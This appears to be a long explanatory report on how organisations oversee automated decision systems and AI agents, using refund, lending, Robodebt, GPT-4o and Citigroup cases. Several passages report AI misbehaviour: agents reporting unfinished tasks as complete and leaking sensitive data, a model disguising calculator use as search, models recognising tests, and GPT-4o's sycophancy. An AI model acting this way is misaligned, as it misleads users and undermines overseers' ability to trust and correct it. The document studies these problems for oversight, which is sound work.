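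The retailer in this invented case receives 10,000 refund claims a week, averaging £50, and currently pays them all. About 300 are fraudulent, which costs £15,000. The director now writes a clearer objective, which is to reduce payments on fraudulent claims to below £9,000 a week and refuse no more than 20 honest claims a week, however little those customers spend. The developers' model sorts a typical week's claims as follows.

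| Estimated fraud probability | Claims | Fraudulent | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 9,300 | 50 | 9,250 |
| 10% to 60% | 500 | 100 | 400 |
| Above 60% | 200 | 150 | 50 |

Refusing the top group automatically would save £7,500 but turn away 50 honest customers. Suppose staff check those 200 claims instead, at £3 each, and refuse 130 fraudulent ones and five honest ones. Fraud then costs £8,500 a week, the checks cost £600, and the retailer meets both parts of its objective.

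Checking the middle group would also save more than it cost. For another £1,500, staff might stop 70 more fraudulent claims, worth £3,500. But if they also refused 20 more honest claims, the total number of honest claims refused would reach 25, which is over the limit. A developer who knew only that the retailer wanted to save money would have refused the top group automatically and sent the middle group to staff.

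Nobody can observe honesty directly, so the limit of 20 also needs a proxy. The retailer could have a second employee investigate a random sample of refusals more thoroughly and count how many they would reverse.

### Why managers lose control of the details

Caetano and colleagues use the term "control gaps" for the ways managers lose their power to instruct and delegate when software takes over from front-line staff. An imprecise objective, such as the director's first instruction, creates one because developers then have to decide who counts as a good customer.

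Managers may also know too little about the technology to instruct developers well. At this retailer, a program that paid every claim would be right 97% of the time and stop no fraud, yet a director who had asked for 95% accuracy might be delighted with it. Caetano and colleagues suggest a control panel that shows the likely effects of different settings, such as how much fraud each would stop and how many honest customers it would turn away. The manager chooses a balance between these effects, and the panel converts it into the model's settings. In 2022 they thought ready-made software for this was at an early stage.

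Developers, meanwhile, may not know the business. If the retailer's records mark some old claims "closed, no refund", a developer might treat them all as fraud, unaware that clerks also used the label for honest claims that arrived after the deadline. The model would then learn to flag late claims as fraud.

The remaining gap is the loss of front-line discretion. A clerk may learn that a customer's parcels keep disappearing because the building's front door doesn't lock. The clerk can pay the refund and suggest a collection point, whereas the software has only a record of five missing parcels. Rules for handing cases to a person restore some of this discretion, but only in situations that somebody described in advance.

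### Setting limits and handing cases to a person

Even a precise objective leaves the system free to pursue it in unwelcome ways, so the owner adds limits.

| What the retailer limits | Rule |
|---|---|
| Amounts | No automatic refund above £150, and no more than £80,000 of refunds in a day without the owner's approval |
| People | No automatic decision about a customer whom staff have recorded as vulnerable |
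| Data | Order, delivery and refund records only; no names or postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity |
| Actions | Refund the original payment card; never refuse a claim, close an account or accuse anyone of fraud |

All of these should be hard blocks. The retailer can enforce the last one by giving the software permission only to pay refunds and pass claims to staff.

The £80,000 daily cap guards against unforeseen faults. On an ordinary day, the retailer pays about £72,000 in refunds. If the system paid one refund in five twice, as in the earlier example, the total would rise to £86,400. The system would reach the cap after about 22 hours, whereas a weekly sample might not reveal the fault for seven days. If refunds exceed £80,000 on the busiest ordinary days, the cap has to be higher and may not catch this fault.

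The system passes a claim to a refund clerk if any of these conditions holds:

- the estimated fraud probability is above 60%;
- the system may not decide the claim alone, because of the amount or the customer;
- the courier's delivery record contradicts the customer's photograph;
- it is the customer's fifth claim in 90 days;
- the customer asks for a person.

Each condition adds to the clerks' work, so the owner should count how many past claims that condition would have sent them. The rules also have to cover what happens if no clerk responds. Here a clerk has two working days to respond, after which the system pays claims of up to £150 and sends larger ones to the owner. The system will pay some fraudulent claims in busy weeks, but honest customers will not have to wait for the backlog to clear.

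These arrangements should be more formal when more is at stake. EDPS (2026) advises more formal and fail-safe oversight where processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and accepts lighter arrangements elsewhere. A page or two may be enough for a system that handles small refunds, but a bank that closes accounts automatically needs much more.

Finally, the owner approves a dated version of the rules. Caetano and colleagues recommend a central register of each system's objectives, constraints, performance indicators and important design decisions. Recording the reasons and the rejected options also helps. If a later manager wants to allow 40 wrongful refusals a week, the record will show who set the limit at 20 and why.

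### An agenda for AI agents

Unlike the refund system, which makes one narrow type of decision, the research leader's email agent from the earlier example makes many. Baum and colleagues show how a series of reasonable decisions by the agent can add up to a result she would reject. Over a week, the agent declines several meetings, each for a good reason, such as a clash with an earlier appointment. Most of the refusals affect students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The leader cares about mentoring, but no single refusal would have alerted her to the problem.

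The paper proposes anticipatory oversight through a "normative agenda", a written statement of the conditions under which the agent acts. The agenda sets out the purposes of the work and their priority, what the agent may do, and which tools and data it may use. It also includes escalation conditions, which determine when the agent must hand a matter back, for instance because it is uncertain, the stakes are high or its overall behaviour is drifting.

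The agenda also contains values, such as mentoring and confidentiality, for cases the rules do not settle. These values are defaults that further facts can overturn. For example, the agent may normally decline unsolicited media requests, but not when the journalist turns out to be a long-standing collaborator.

Baum and colleagues do not expect anyone to write a complete agenda at the first attempt. The leader looks for patterns across many of the agent's actions and revises the agenda. She may discover a commitment she had never written down, or a conflict the agenda left the agent to resolve. Students and colleagues may also raise reasonable objections. She can review the agent's actions and revise the agenda after each working period, with broader reviews at longer intervals and whenever her role changes.

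The process can fail in four ways.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example | Who has to answer for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda is incomplete or unsuitable | The leader does not mention supervision | The leader |
| Translation | The system cannot put the agenda into a form the agent can use | The software reduces a priority for supervision to a search for the word "student" | The provider |
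| Compliance | The agent does not follow the agenda while it runs | The agent forwards a manuscript that it should keep confidential | The provider |
| Inspection | Nobody compares the agent's conduct with the agenda | The leader skips her review, or the logs are too long to read | The leader, or the provider if the logs are unusable |

According to Baum and colleagues, the leader may have a duty to explain herself to the people affected by a harm even when she did everything properly, because her role gave her the opportunity to take precautions. Whether she deserves blame depends on her explanation, and legal liability is a separate question.

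One objection is that all this creates an illusion of control, because an agenda, an inspection schedule and a file of revisions look like oversight even if nobody uses them to change what the agent does. Baum and colleagues concede that their approach doesn't prevent this illusion, but reply that it makes the illusion easier to recognise. They distinguish an agenda that gives reasons from a list of boxes to tick, and studying patterns of behaviour from filing logs. They also hold the leader answerable whether or not she completed the paperwork.

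The reply is modest, and it works only if somebody looks closely enough to notice. Under the paper's definition of control, an agent follows an agenda only if its behaviour changes when the agenda changes, which suggests a better test. The leader could add a priority for supervision and count how many students the agent turns away the following week. If the number stays the same with a similar set of requests, the agenda is having no effect.

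Current agents may well fail such tests. Baum and colleagues cite a live trial by Shapira and colleagues in which agents disclosed sensitive information and reported unfinished tasks as complete. If a high-risk agent cannot meet their conditions, Baum and colleagues would postpone its use rather than lower the standard.

### What developers do before an agent starts

Software developers already do some of this work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who used coding agents in their jobs. Besides monitoring agents and reviewing their output, developers oversaw agents in two ways before they started. In "a priori control", developers adjust settings, write standing instructions or list files that the agent must never delete. In "co-planning", they work out a plan with the agent, divide the job into small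 pieces they can test separately, and sometimes write the crucial lines of code themselves.

The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. The researchers suspect this was because small tasks finish quickly. Correcting an agent halfway through was also unreliable, and one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the instruction and start again. This fits Baum and colleagues' view that effective supervision has to shift towards the time before and after the agent acts. But planning had not replaced later review, which the developers discussed more than any other kind of oversight.

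Some developers spent a long time on configuration, while one accepted the default settings. Several felt they had little control over the agent whatever they did. They also struggled to judge how much detail to give it. One described asking for a route from X to Y with a break at T. An agent may write code for exactly that journey, when the developer wanted a general setting for the length of a stop.

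Some developers then relied on the plan when they reviewed the result, assuming the agent had followed it. That assumption would hide what Baum and colleagues call a compliance failure.

The interviews took place in July and August 2025. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviewers asked what people did before, during and after an agent's work, so the four categories partly reflect the questions. The study is good evidence that developers do preventive work, but it did not measure how many errors this prevents.

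### How an impact assessment changes a design

A team that writes its own rules may overlook people outside the team. In an impact assessment, the team must answer a standard set of questions about who could be harmed and how badly. In Canada, the answers also determine which controls a federal department must adopt.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. The risk questions cover matters such as the system's data, how reversible its decisions are, and its effects on people's rights, health and income. If the safeguards earn at least 80% of their points, the department deducts 15% from its risk score. The final percentage places the system in one of four levels.

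The table combines these levels with the controls in the directive as it stood before its June 2025 amendments.

| Level | Score | Typical effects | Outside experts | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | None | Software may decide | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | Probably reversible and short-term | At least one | Software may decide | No special approval |
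| III | 51–75% | Hard to reverse and continuing | At least one | A person | The department's deputy head |
| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible and perpetual | At least two | A person | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

Suppose a department plans a benefits system that scores 90 risk points, or 53%. That puts it at Level III, where a person has to make every final decision. The department can accept that and hire officers, or it can change the design. Questions about data carry up to 55 points, so it might stop using an unnecessary sensitive source. It could also add better audit trails and a clearer appeals process. If those safeguards bring its safeguard score to 62 of the 77 points, its risk score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and the system moves to Level II. With 61 points, it would remain at Level III.

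Departments complete the assessment when design begins and again before launch to check that the answers match what they built. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* tells the outside experts to verify the impact level first, and not to continue until the department has dealt with any discrepancies. They then examine matters such as data quality, fairness and security. Major problems often require substantial changes before launch. The responsible assistant deputy minister receives the experts' report and the department's response before the system starts.

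Under the tool's instructions, departments should choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is a weakness in the scoring, because not knowing the answer to a risk question lowers the score. A team that has never investigated whether its system harms disabled applicants may get a lower risk score than a team that investigated and found a problem. The outside experts could notice this, but they review only systems at Level II or above, so they don't review a system that is placed at Level I because its department didn't know the answers.

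There is little direct evidence on whether such assessments work. A convincing study would compare errors or successful appeals in similar systems with and without an assessment. Canada's reviews have relied mainly on feedback. People whom the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat consulted for its third review of the directive wanted better assessments, stronger oversight and a check on whether the existing requirements worked. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* reports that, after the fourth review, the government made senior officials more accountable and added more detailed questions to the tool. These changes suggest that the earlier version left gaps, but they do not show how much harm either version prevented.

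Article 27 of the EU's AI Act will require a similar exercise for Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. It covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use high-risk AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before first using a system, they must describe how they will use it, whom it may affect, what harms are likely, how humans will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must then notify the authority that supervises the market. Unlike in Canada, a worrying answer does not automatically lead to stricter controls, because Article 27 has no scoring system.

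### Robodebt and the question of legality

Canada's questionnaire also asks whether a project needs new legal authority. Australia's federal government introduced the Robodebt scheme in 2015 to recover overpaid welfare benefits without a sound answer to that question. Previously, officials had compared tax and welfare records to find discrepancies, and staff gathered more evidence on some of them before deciding that a person owed money. Caetano and colleagues explain that under Robodebt, a discrepancy triggered a letter, and the system raised a debt if the recipient did not reply.

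The calculation assumed that people earned their income evenly over the year. For example, someone might earn A$26,000 from July to December, then lose their job and claim benefits from January to June. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, their income is A$1,000 a fortnight, so they appear to have earned A$13,000 while receiving benefits, although they earned nothing in those months.

The law required officials to be satisfied that a debt existed, and an average could not establish that, so the central rule was unlawful from the start. Faster monitoring or more accurate arithmetic would not have fixed this, because the system was unlawful even when it worked as designed. Comparing the same records had been a reasonable way to choose cases for staff to investigate, but it became unlawful when the government treated the result as proof.

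In July 2023, a Royal Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that when officials sought legal advice in 2014, before the system ran, government lawyers warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation. The officials went ahead, and the proposal reached Cabinet without that warning. The government stopped relying on averages alone only in November 2019.

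In 2021 the Federal Court approved a class action settlement. The government agreed to repay more than A$750 million and to cancel more than A$1.7 billion in outstanding debts. It also paid A$112 million in compensation, though Caetano and colleagues put the figure at A$122 million. In September 2025 it agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million to settle another legal challenge, subject to the court's approval.

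## Finding out how the system will decide before full release

Anyone who compared Robodebt's averaging rule with the welfare law could have found the fault without running the system. Many other faults appear only when a system processes real cases. Organisations therefore run a series of tests, starting with reading the rules, which takes little effort and harms nobody, and ending with a release to a small share of real cases.

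### Reading the rules and changing the inputs

If people wrote the rules, a lawyer or an experienced clerk can read them and look for situations the rules handle badly. The retailer's system, for example, passes a customer's fifth claim in 90 days to a clerk, and a careful reader might ask whether cancelled claims count. But reading the rules doesn't reveal how often a situation will occur, or whether the data will be in the form they require. The bank's rules look the same whether the data feed supplies monthly or annual incomes.

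Caetano and colleagues warn that a system that learns from data may have no readable rules. Some models are designed to be easier to inspect. A traditional credit scorecard adds a fixed number of points for each answer, and an explainable boosting machine has a curve for each input that shows how much it raises or lowers the prediction. A doctor could see from such a curve that a model treats asthma as lowering a patient's risk. An organisation that buys a system may never see inside it, so Caetano and colleagues suggest asking the supplier which data it used for testing, what the results were, how the system should perform on different data, and when the supplier last updated the model.

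Anyone who can query the system can also change one input at a time. The bank could resubmit the application that scored 88% with $1,000 more income and nothing else changed. If the estimate falls, something is probably wrong. Language models may answer the same question differently each time, so one comparison proves little. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected 30 answers to each version of a question. Google's Gemma model misstated the range of one short function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made that mistake in only one of 30.

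Software can now do much of this questioning. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare, then planted one flaw in each of 24 copies, such as reversing the effect of age. OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra could only submit invented patients and read the predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The one flaw it missed was the smallest reversal.

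A script that the researchers wrote found all 24. Both the script and the instructions to GPT-6 Astra named the three kinds of flaw to look for, so the experiment doesn't show whether either would find a kind that nobody had thought of. GPT-6 Astra also reported far more problems than the researchers had planted. Of 1,089 reports that the researchers could check, 60% failed a test they had fixed in advance. Most of those described real but small effects, but the rest, 15% of the 1,089, described problems that the researchers could not find in the models at all. A person or another program has to sort such a list before anyone acts on it.

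Changing one input at a time misses faults that depend on a combination of inputs. An application form with 20 yes-or-no questions allows 20 single changes, 190 pairs of changes and more than a million sets of answers. Querying a model also shows only what it predicts, and those predictions may be false. GPT-6 Astra found 601 unexpected relationships in the eight unflawed models, but only 11% held among later patients, compared with 6% of relationships that the researchers chose at random.

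### Replaying past cases

An organisation can test its predictions by running the new system on old cases and comparing its decisions with what happened. The retailer could replay last year's refund claims and count how many the system would have passed to clerks. The developers must not have trained the system on these claims, and it should receive only the information the retailer had at the time. If the records include notes that clerks added after investigating, the system may do well in the replay but badly on live claims.

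*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) reports how well replays predict the behaviour of OpenAI's own models. The company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last answer and has the unreleased model write a new one. Another model counts instances of 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. After release, the company repeats the count on real conversations with the new model. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a behaviour that occurred 10 times in 100,000 messages might have been forecast to occur 15 times.

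Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report mixed results in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. When the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replays correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, against seven of 13 for an older set of deliberately difficult prompts. But for one model, GPT-5.4, replays were no better on average than assuming that it would behave like its predecessor. The worst forecast for that model, of how often it would use a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, was 21 times too low. The researchers attribute this error mainly to differences between the replay's tools and the real ones.

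Each replay covered only one answer, so it could not show how a user would respond. Old cases can also go out of date. OpenAI warns that conversations from a few years ago may not reveal today's failures, because people now use AI differently.

### The outcomes nobody recorded

Replays are harder for the bank, because it never learned whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. If managers want to lower the cut-off from 92% to 87%, the change affects only the applicants in between, and the bank refused almost all of them. Loan officers may have overridden a few of these refusals, but they presumably chose applicants who looked better than their scores.

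Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses a parallel case in bail decisions, where courts never learn how the defendants they detained before trial would have behaved if released.

The error can be large. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, an online lender that had approved 1,967 small loans in Spain at random. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those Monedo had accepted in the normal way. The refused applicants can't explain the whole gap, because even if all 18,047 of them had fallen that far behind, the rate for accepted and refused applicants together would have been about 58%. The random sample must therefore have differed in some other way too. Still, a lender that tested its model only on accepted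 customers would have been far too optimistic.

Collecting more of the same data doesn't help, as this example adapted from *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) shows. A lender knows the outcomes for a quarter of its applicants, and half of those repaid. One model predicts that everybody will repay and another that nobody will, so each is wrong about half of the known cases. If all the other applicants would have repaid, the first model is wrong about 12.5% of all applicants and the second about 87.5%. If none of the others would have repaid, the figures are reversed, but the lender's records are the same.

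The lender therefore has to make an assumption about how refused applicants would have repaid, or collect new outcomes. Kozodoi and colleagues estimate the missing outcomes from an existing score, draw them at random many times and average the results. On the Monedo data, this predicted a model's real performance much more accurately than testing on accepted customers alone. Mansouri instead assumes a limit on how much refused applicants can differ from known borrowers, and calculates the best and worst results within that limit. For example, if half of the known borrowers repaid, and the odds of repayment among similar refused applicants are between half and twice as high, then between a third and two-thirds of those applicants would have repaid.

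Mansouri also shows that the amount of uncertainty a lender removes depends on which outcomes it recovers. In experiments that concealed known loan repayments, recovering about 16% of them removed 61% of the uncertainty when the method chose the cases and 16% when they were chosen at random. A lender can recover an outcome only if one exists, for instance because the applicant borrowed from another lender.

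Otherwise it has to make some of the loans. Suppose the bank lends to 500 randomly chosen applicants with scores between 87% and 92%, averaging 89.5%. If the scores are right, it can expect to lose about $125 a loan, or $62,500, before counting any later business. It would then know the group's repayment rate to within about 2.7 percentage points. That is enough to discover that only 80% repay, but hardly enough to tell 89.5% from 92%. The bank should also keep the test small because a loan can harm someone who cannot repay it.

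### Shadow running and staged release

In a shadow run, the system receives live cases and records its decisions, but only those made by the old system or the staff take effect. This would have exposed the bank's faulty income feed on the first morning, when approvals collapsed, without any wrong letters going out. A shadow run also shows whether the system can keep up and how much work it passes to people.

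Staff learn most from the cases where the new system and the old one disagree. If a new lending system disagrees with the old one on 5% of 200 daily applications, a loan officer has ten cases a day to read. Staff learn less when the systems agree, because both may have made the same mistake.

A shadow run usually stops just before the step that changes anything, so it doesn't test the payment system or the letter printer. Those need a separate test across connected systems, which Citigroup failed to carry out. The organisation also has to install the tested version on every machine, which the trading firm Knight Capital did not do when it updated its software.

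A test in which the system's decisions don't take effect can't show how people would react to them. Fraudsters have no reason to look for the system's weaknesses, and a bank still doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid. AI agents are especially hard to test this way because each step depends on the result of the one before. If an agent only simulates sending an email, no reply comes back. OpenAI faced this problem when it replayed the work of coding agents, so it had another language model imitate the tools' responses. Once that model had the original files and a database of past responses, a program that tried to tell imitation sessions from real ones did little better than chance.

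In a staged release, the system's decisions take effect for a small share of cases at first, perhaps 1%, then 10%, then all. The organisation should choose the cases at random, because a branch that volunteers may have unusually keen staff or unusually simple cases. It should also decide beforehand what result would stop the release.

Starting with a small share of cases limits the damage a fault can do. At 1% of cases, the duplicate-refund fault would cost £6 an hour instead of £600, but it would also be harder to notice, because a duplicate payment would occur only about once every eight hours. Some problems don't appear at all at 1%, because the clerks can easily handle a hundredth of the referrals and fraudsters may not yet have discovered what the system lets through. Detecting slow harms depends more on time than on volume, so a lender that increases the share every week will reach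 full release long before the first borrowers default.

### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose a system makes a certain serious error in a share *p* of cases. If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper limit, which is the highest error rate that remains plausible after a test with no errors. For small *p*, the limit is about 3/*n*.

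Ruling out an error rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without an error. Ten thousand are not enough, because a system with exactly that error rate would pass a test of that size 37% of the time. If one error turns up, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 4.7/*n* for *n* cases, so the test needs about 47,000 cases.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean cases needed | Time for the bank (200 applications a day) | Time for the retailer (10,000 claims a week) |
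|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1.5 days | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 15 days | 2 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 150 days | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 4 years | 30 weeks |

These times apply only if the system handles every case. In a 1% release, the retailer's three weeks become almost six years, so a staged release can't show that an error is very rare. An error rate of 1 in 10,000 may also be too high, since for this retailer it means one serious error a week.

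The rule also assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they catch only half, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. The cases must also be independent, and 30,000 near-copies of the same claim are not. In Liu and Yang's experiment, the three runs on each flawed model always gave the same result, so the researchers counted 24 results instead of 72 and estimated that the true success rate was between 80% and 99%.

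The inference holds only while the system and the mix of cases stay the same. Suppose the retailer tests 30,000 claims in summer, finds no errors and starts selling gift vouchers in November. Voucher claims make up 2% of the total, and the system gets one in 50 of them wrong. The overall error rate is now at least 1 in 2,500, four times the rate that the test seemed to rule out. Since the summer claims included no vouchers, even a million would not have revealed this fault. A software update, a retrained model or a new courier can have the same effect. The organisation then has to count again from zero for the cases affected. An error that was rare in testing can also become common because a fraudster who finds a weakness will repeat the successful claim.

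Some AI models can recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 classified traditional tests as tests almost 100% of the time, but did so for only 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it, and a clean result is then weak evidence of how the model will behave afterwards.

### Whether understanding a model improves control

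Many proposals for "explainable" AI assume that people who understand a model will control it better. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this assumption in an experiment that later researchers have built on. The researchers asked 1,250 people to estimate the prices of New York flats, most of them with a model's help. The model used either two or eight facts about each flat, and people saw either its formula or only its answers. It gave the same answers in every version.

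People who saw the two-fact formula were best at predicting the model's output, but they were no better at estimating prices. One invented flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it priced the flat far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than those who couldn't. The result was the same with 750 new participants and lower prices.

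The researchers suspected that the formula distracted people from the odd layout. When they added a note pointing out unusual flats, the difference almost disappeared. People who saw the formula also corrected the model better in an experiment where they had to write down their own estimates first.

More recently, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) tested what makes an algorithm predictable in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*. They showed 1,250 people posts that one of 25 algorithms had ranked, and asked which of two new posts it would rank higher. People were right 85% of the time when the algorithm followed a single, familiar idea and applied it much as they would. For the other algorithms, they were right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. Technical simplicity made little difference. For example, people could predict how a large language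 model would rank posts by writing quality, but not a ranking based on a simple count of words like "I" and "my".

There is less evidence on whether people notice a model's errors. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, gave 42 people a deliberately weakened model for forecasting bicycle rentals, with curves showing the effect of each input. Participants' own forecasts were off by 99 rentals on average, compared with 121 for the model. When asked where the model was weak, they chose the right range 33% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. But all participants saw the curves and practised on 16 cases with the true answers, so the improvement may have come from the practice rather than the curves. The researchers present these results as preliminary.

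*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) studied models that first identify recognisable features, which people can then correct. People intervened more often when the model was inaccurate, which is encouraging, although their corrections weren't necessarily right. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) reviews earlier work and finds that the effects of explanations vary widely and that explanations can make people more willing to accept wrong answers.

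*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a plausible reason for the mixed results. Its re-analysis of two earlier studies found that explanations helped people detect deception. They helped little when people judged whether a text was positive or negative, because they added almost nothing to what readers could already see for themselves.

Tools that read a model's internal activity have not solved the problem either. Karvonen and colleagues gave three such tools to AI agents and asked them to predict whether a change in a prompt would change a model's behaviour. The agents predicted no better with any of the tools than they did by reading the conversation alone. This result doesn't rule out other uses, because the study didn't test the tools with people, and the same kinds of tool had helped in earlier tests with artificially planted behaviour.

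Predicting a model's output and catching its errors are separate skills. Someone who knows the formula can work out the price it will give a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms, but needs to know about flats to see that the price is absurd. Understanding a model is therefore most useful to experts who have time to examine it, like the doctors who questioned the asthma result. For staff working through a queue of cases, a warning that a case is unusual may help more than seeing the formula. Most of the evidence comes from members of the public doing short online tasks, so an organisation should test its own reviewers.

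### OpenAI's withdrawn update

In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, even though the update had been through most of these kinds of test. The new version was sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explained that the company had given too much weight to short-term feedback. A second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and described the decision to release the update. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including one that trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been holding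 sycophancy in check.

Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests on prepared questions, safety tests, and hands-on trials by experienced staff. It then gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users in an A/B test. The automated test results were generally good, and the users seemed to like the update. Some of the expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they had not named sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no release test for it. OpenAI decided to release the update based on the test results and user reactions, despite the testers' unease.

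The full release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. The test used measures such as ratings and usage as proxies for whether the model was good for people, and flattery can improve ratings. Adding users would only have made OpenAI more certain that people liked the update. The only warning came from the testers, and it was too vague to outweigh the figures. OpenAI could have made it more precise by asking the old and new models about the same bad plans and counting how often each approved.

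OpenAI promised to let behavioural problems, including deception, unreliability and problems of personality, block a release even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on trials more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model first, and announce even subtle updates with their known limitations. The replays of past conversations came later, and by June 2026 OpenAI was using them in its safety reviews before release. They might have exposed the sycophancy in 2025, since they use ordinary conversations instead of prepared questions, but only if a person or program reading the answers had recognised it as a fault.

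## Checking individual decisions before they take effect

Tests can show an organisation how often a system goes wrong, but they can't stop a particular wrong decision. To do that, the organisation can check each decision before it takes effect, using a hard block, a soft block, a person's approval, or an automated check in which a second program judges the case.

| Check | Main cost | Typical failure |
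|---|---|---|
| Hard block | Unusual but correct decisions have to wait | The error is below the limit, or nobody set a limit for it |
| Soft block | Interruptions | People override warnings out of habit |
| Human approval | Staff time and delay | The reviewer doesn't notice the error |
| Automated check | Building, testing and running a second program | The program misjudges the context or relies on the same bad data |

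### What each check costs

The retailer's £150 limit on automatic refunds is a hard block. Software can apply it consistently to any number of refunds at almost no cost. But the limit is based only on the amount, so a £45 refund to the wrong customer goes through and a genuine £160 refund has to wait. Replaying last year's refunds with a tighter limit would show how many correct ones it would stop.

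A soft block suits cases where the person making the decision may know better than the rule. If a bank clerk enters a payment ten times larger than usual, a warning makes the clerk look again, and the clerk may know that the customer is buying a house. Soft blocks work only while warnings are rare and usually worth reading. Suppose 10 of 10,000 payments are wrong, and the software flags eight of those along with 2% of the correct ones. The clerks then see about 208 warnings, 200 of them false alarms, and will soon learn to click through without reading.

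Human approval is the most expensive check. If an organisation makes 10,000 decisions a day and reviewers spend two minutes on each, it needs about 333 hours of review a day. That takes about 42 reviewers, each working eight hours and handling nearly 240 decisions, before allowing for breaks, holidays or training.

The organisation could instead send reviewers only the most doubtful 5% of decisions and allow ten minutes for each. That would take between 10 and 11 people, but they could catch only the errors in the decisions they receive. If those decisions include 60% of all errors and reviewers notice 80% of them, they catch 48% of all errors.

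An automated check is usually cheap enough to run on every decision, and unlike a hard block, it can take the circumstances into account. But it may repeat the first system's mistakes, for instance if both use the bank's faulty income feed.

### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup Global Markets, the US bank's London trading firm, meant to sell European shares worth $58 million. The trader made the first mistake, but software turned it into hundreds of orders and began to carry them out. Two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), later fined the firm a total of £61.6 million.

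According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units of a share index instead of the field for the value in dollars. A unit cost more than $7,600, so this created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. The trader then checked a field that normally shows an order's value. A data feed was down, so the software had substituted a price of −1, and the field showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

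At 08:56 a window appeared with 711 warnings, with only the first 18 lines visible without scrolling. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) counts 65 of them as hard blocks and the rest as soft blocks. The trader could cancel the whole order or override all the soft warnings with one click, and overrode them without scrolling down. One of those warnings concerned the order's total value, which was far above a $100 million soft limit, but it was at the bottom of the list and, because of the missing data, didn't give the total. A second window showed that about $196 billion of orders remained, and the trader clicked "OK".

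The hard blocks cancelled 58 orders that were individually too large. They did not stop the rest because the European desk had no hard block on the total value of a group of orders. Citigroup had used one on its New York desk since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but had never introduced it on the European desk, where it would have cancelled the entire group.

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
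| Trader's order | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard blocks cancelled | 58 | $248bn |
| Trading system received | 291 | $196bn |
| Trading system rejected | 7 | $7bn |
| Trading system accepted for sale | 284 | $189bn |

The regulators' totals appear to disagree because they describe different stages. The PRA gives $196 billion as the value of the orders that reached the trading system. The FCA (2024) writes in a shorter public summary that controls blocked $255 billion and let $189 billion through. The $255 billion includes the $248 billion that the hard blocks cancelled and the $7 billion that the trading system rejected because of missing data and closed markets.

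The trading system was supposed to sell the shares in small portions over the day, which limited the damage. Further automatic controls suspended 242 of the 284 orders during the sale. One of these controls suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by 15%. Staff had raised this threshold from 5% in March 2020 because the pandemic had made markets volatile, and nobody had reviewed it since.

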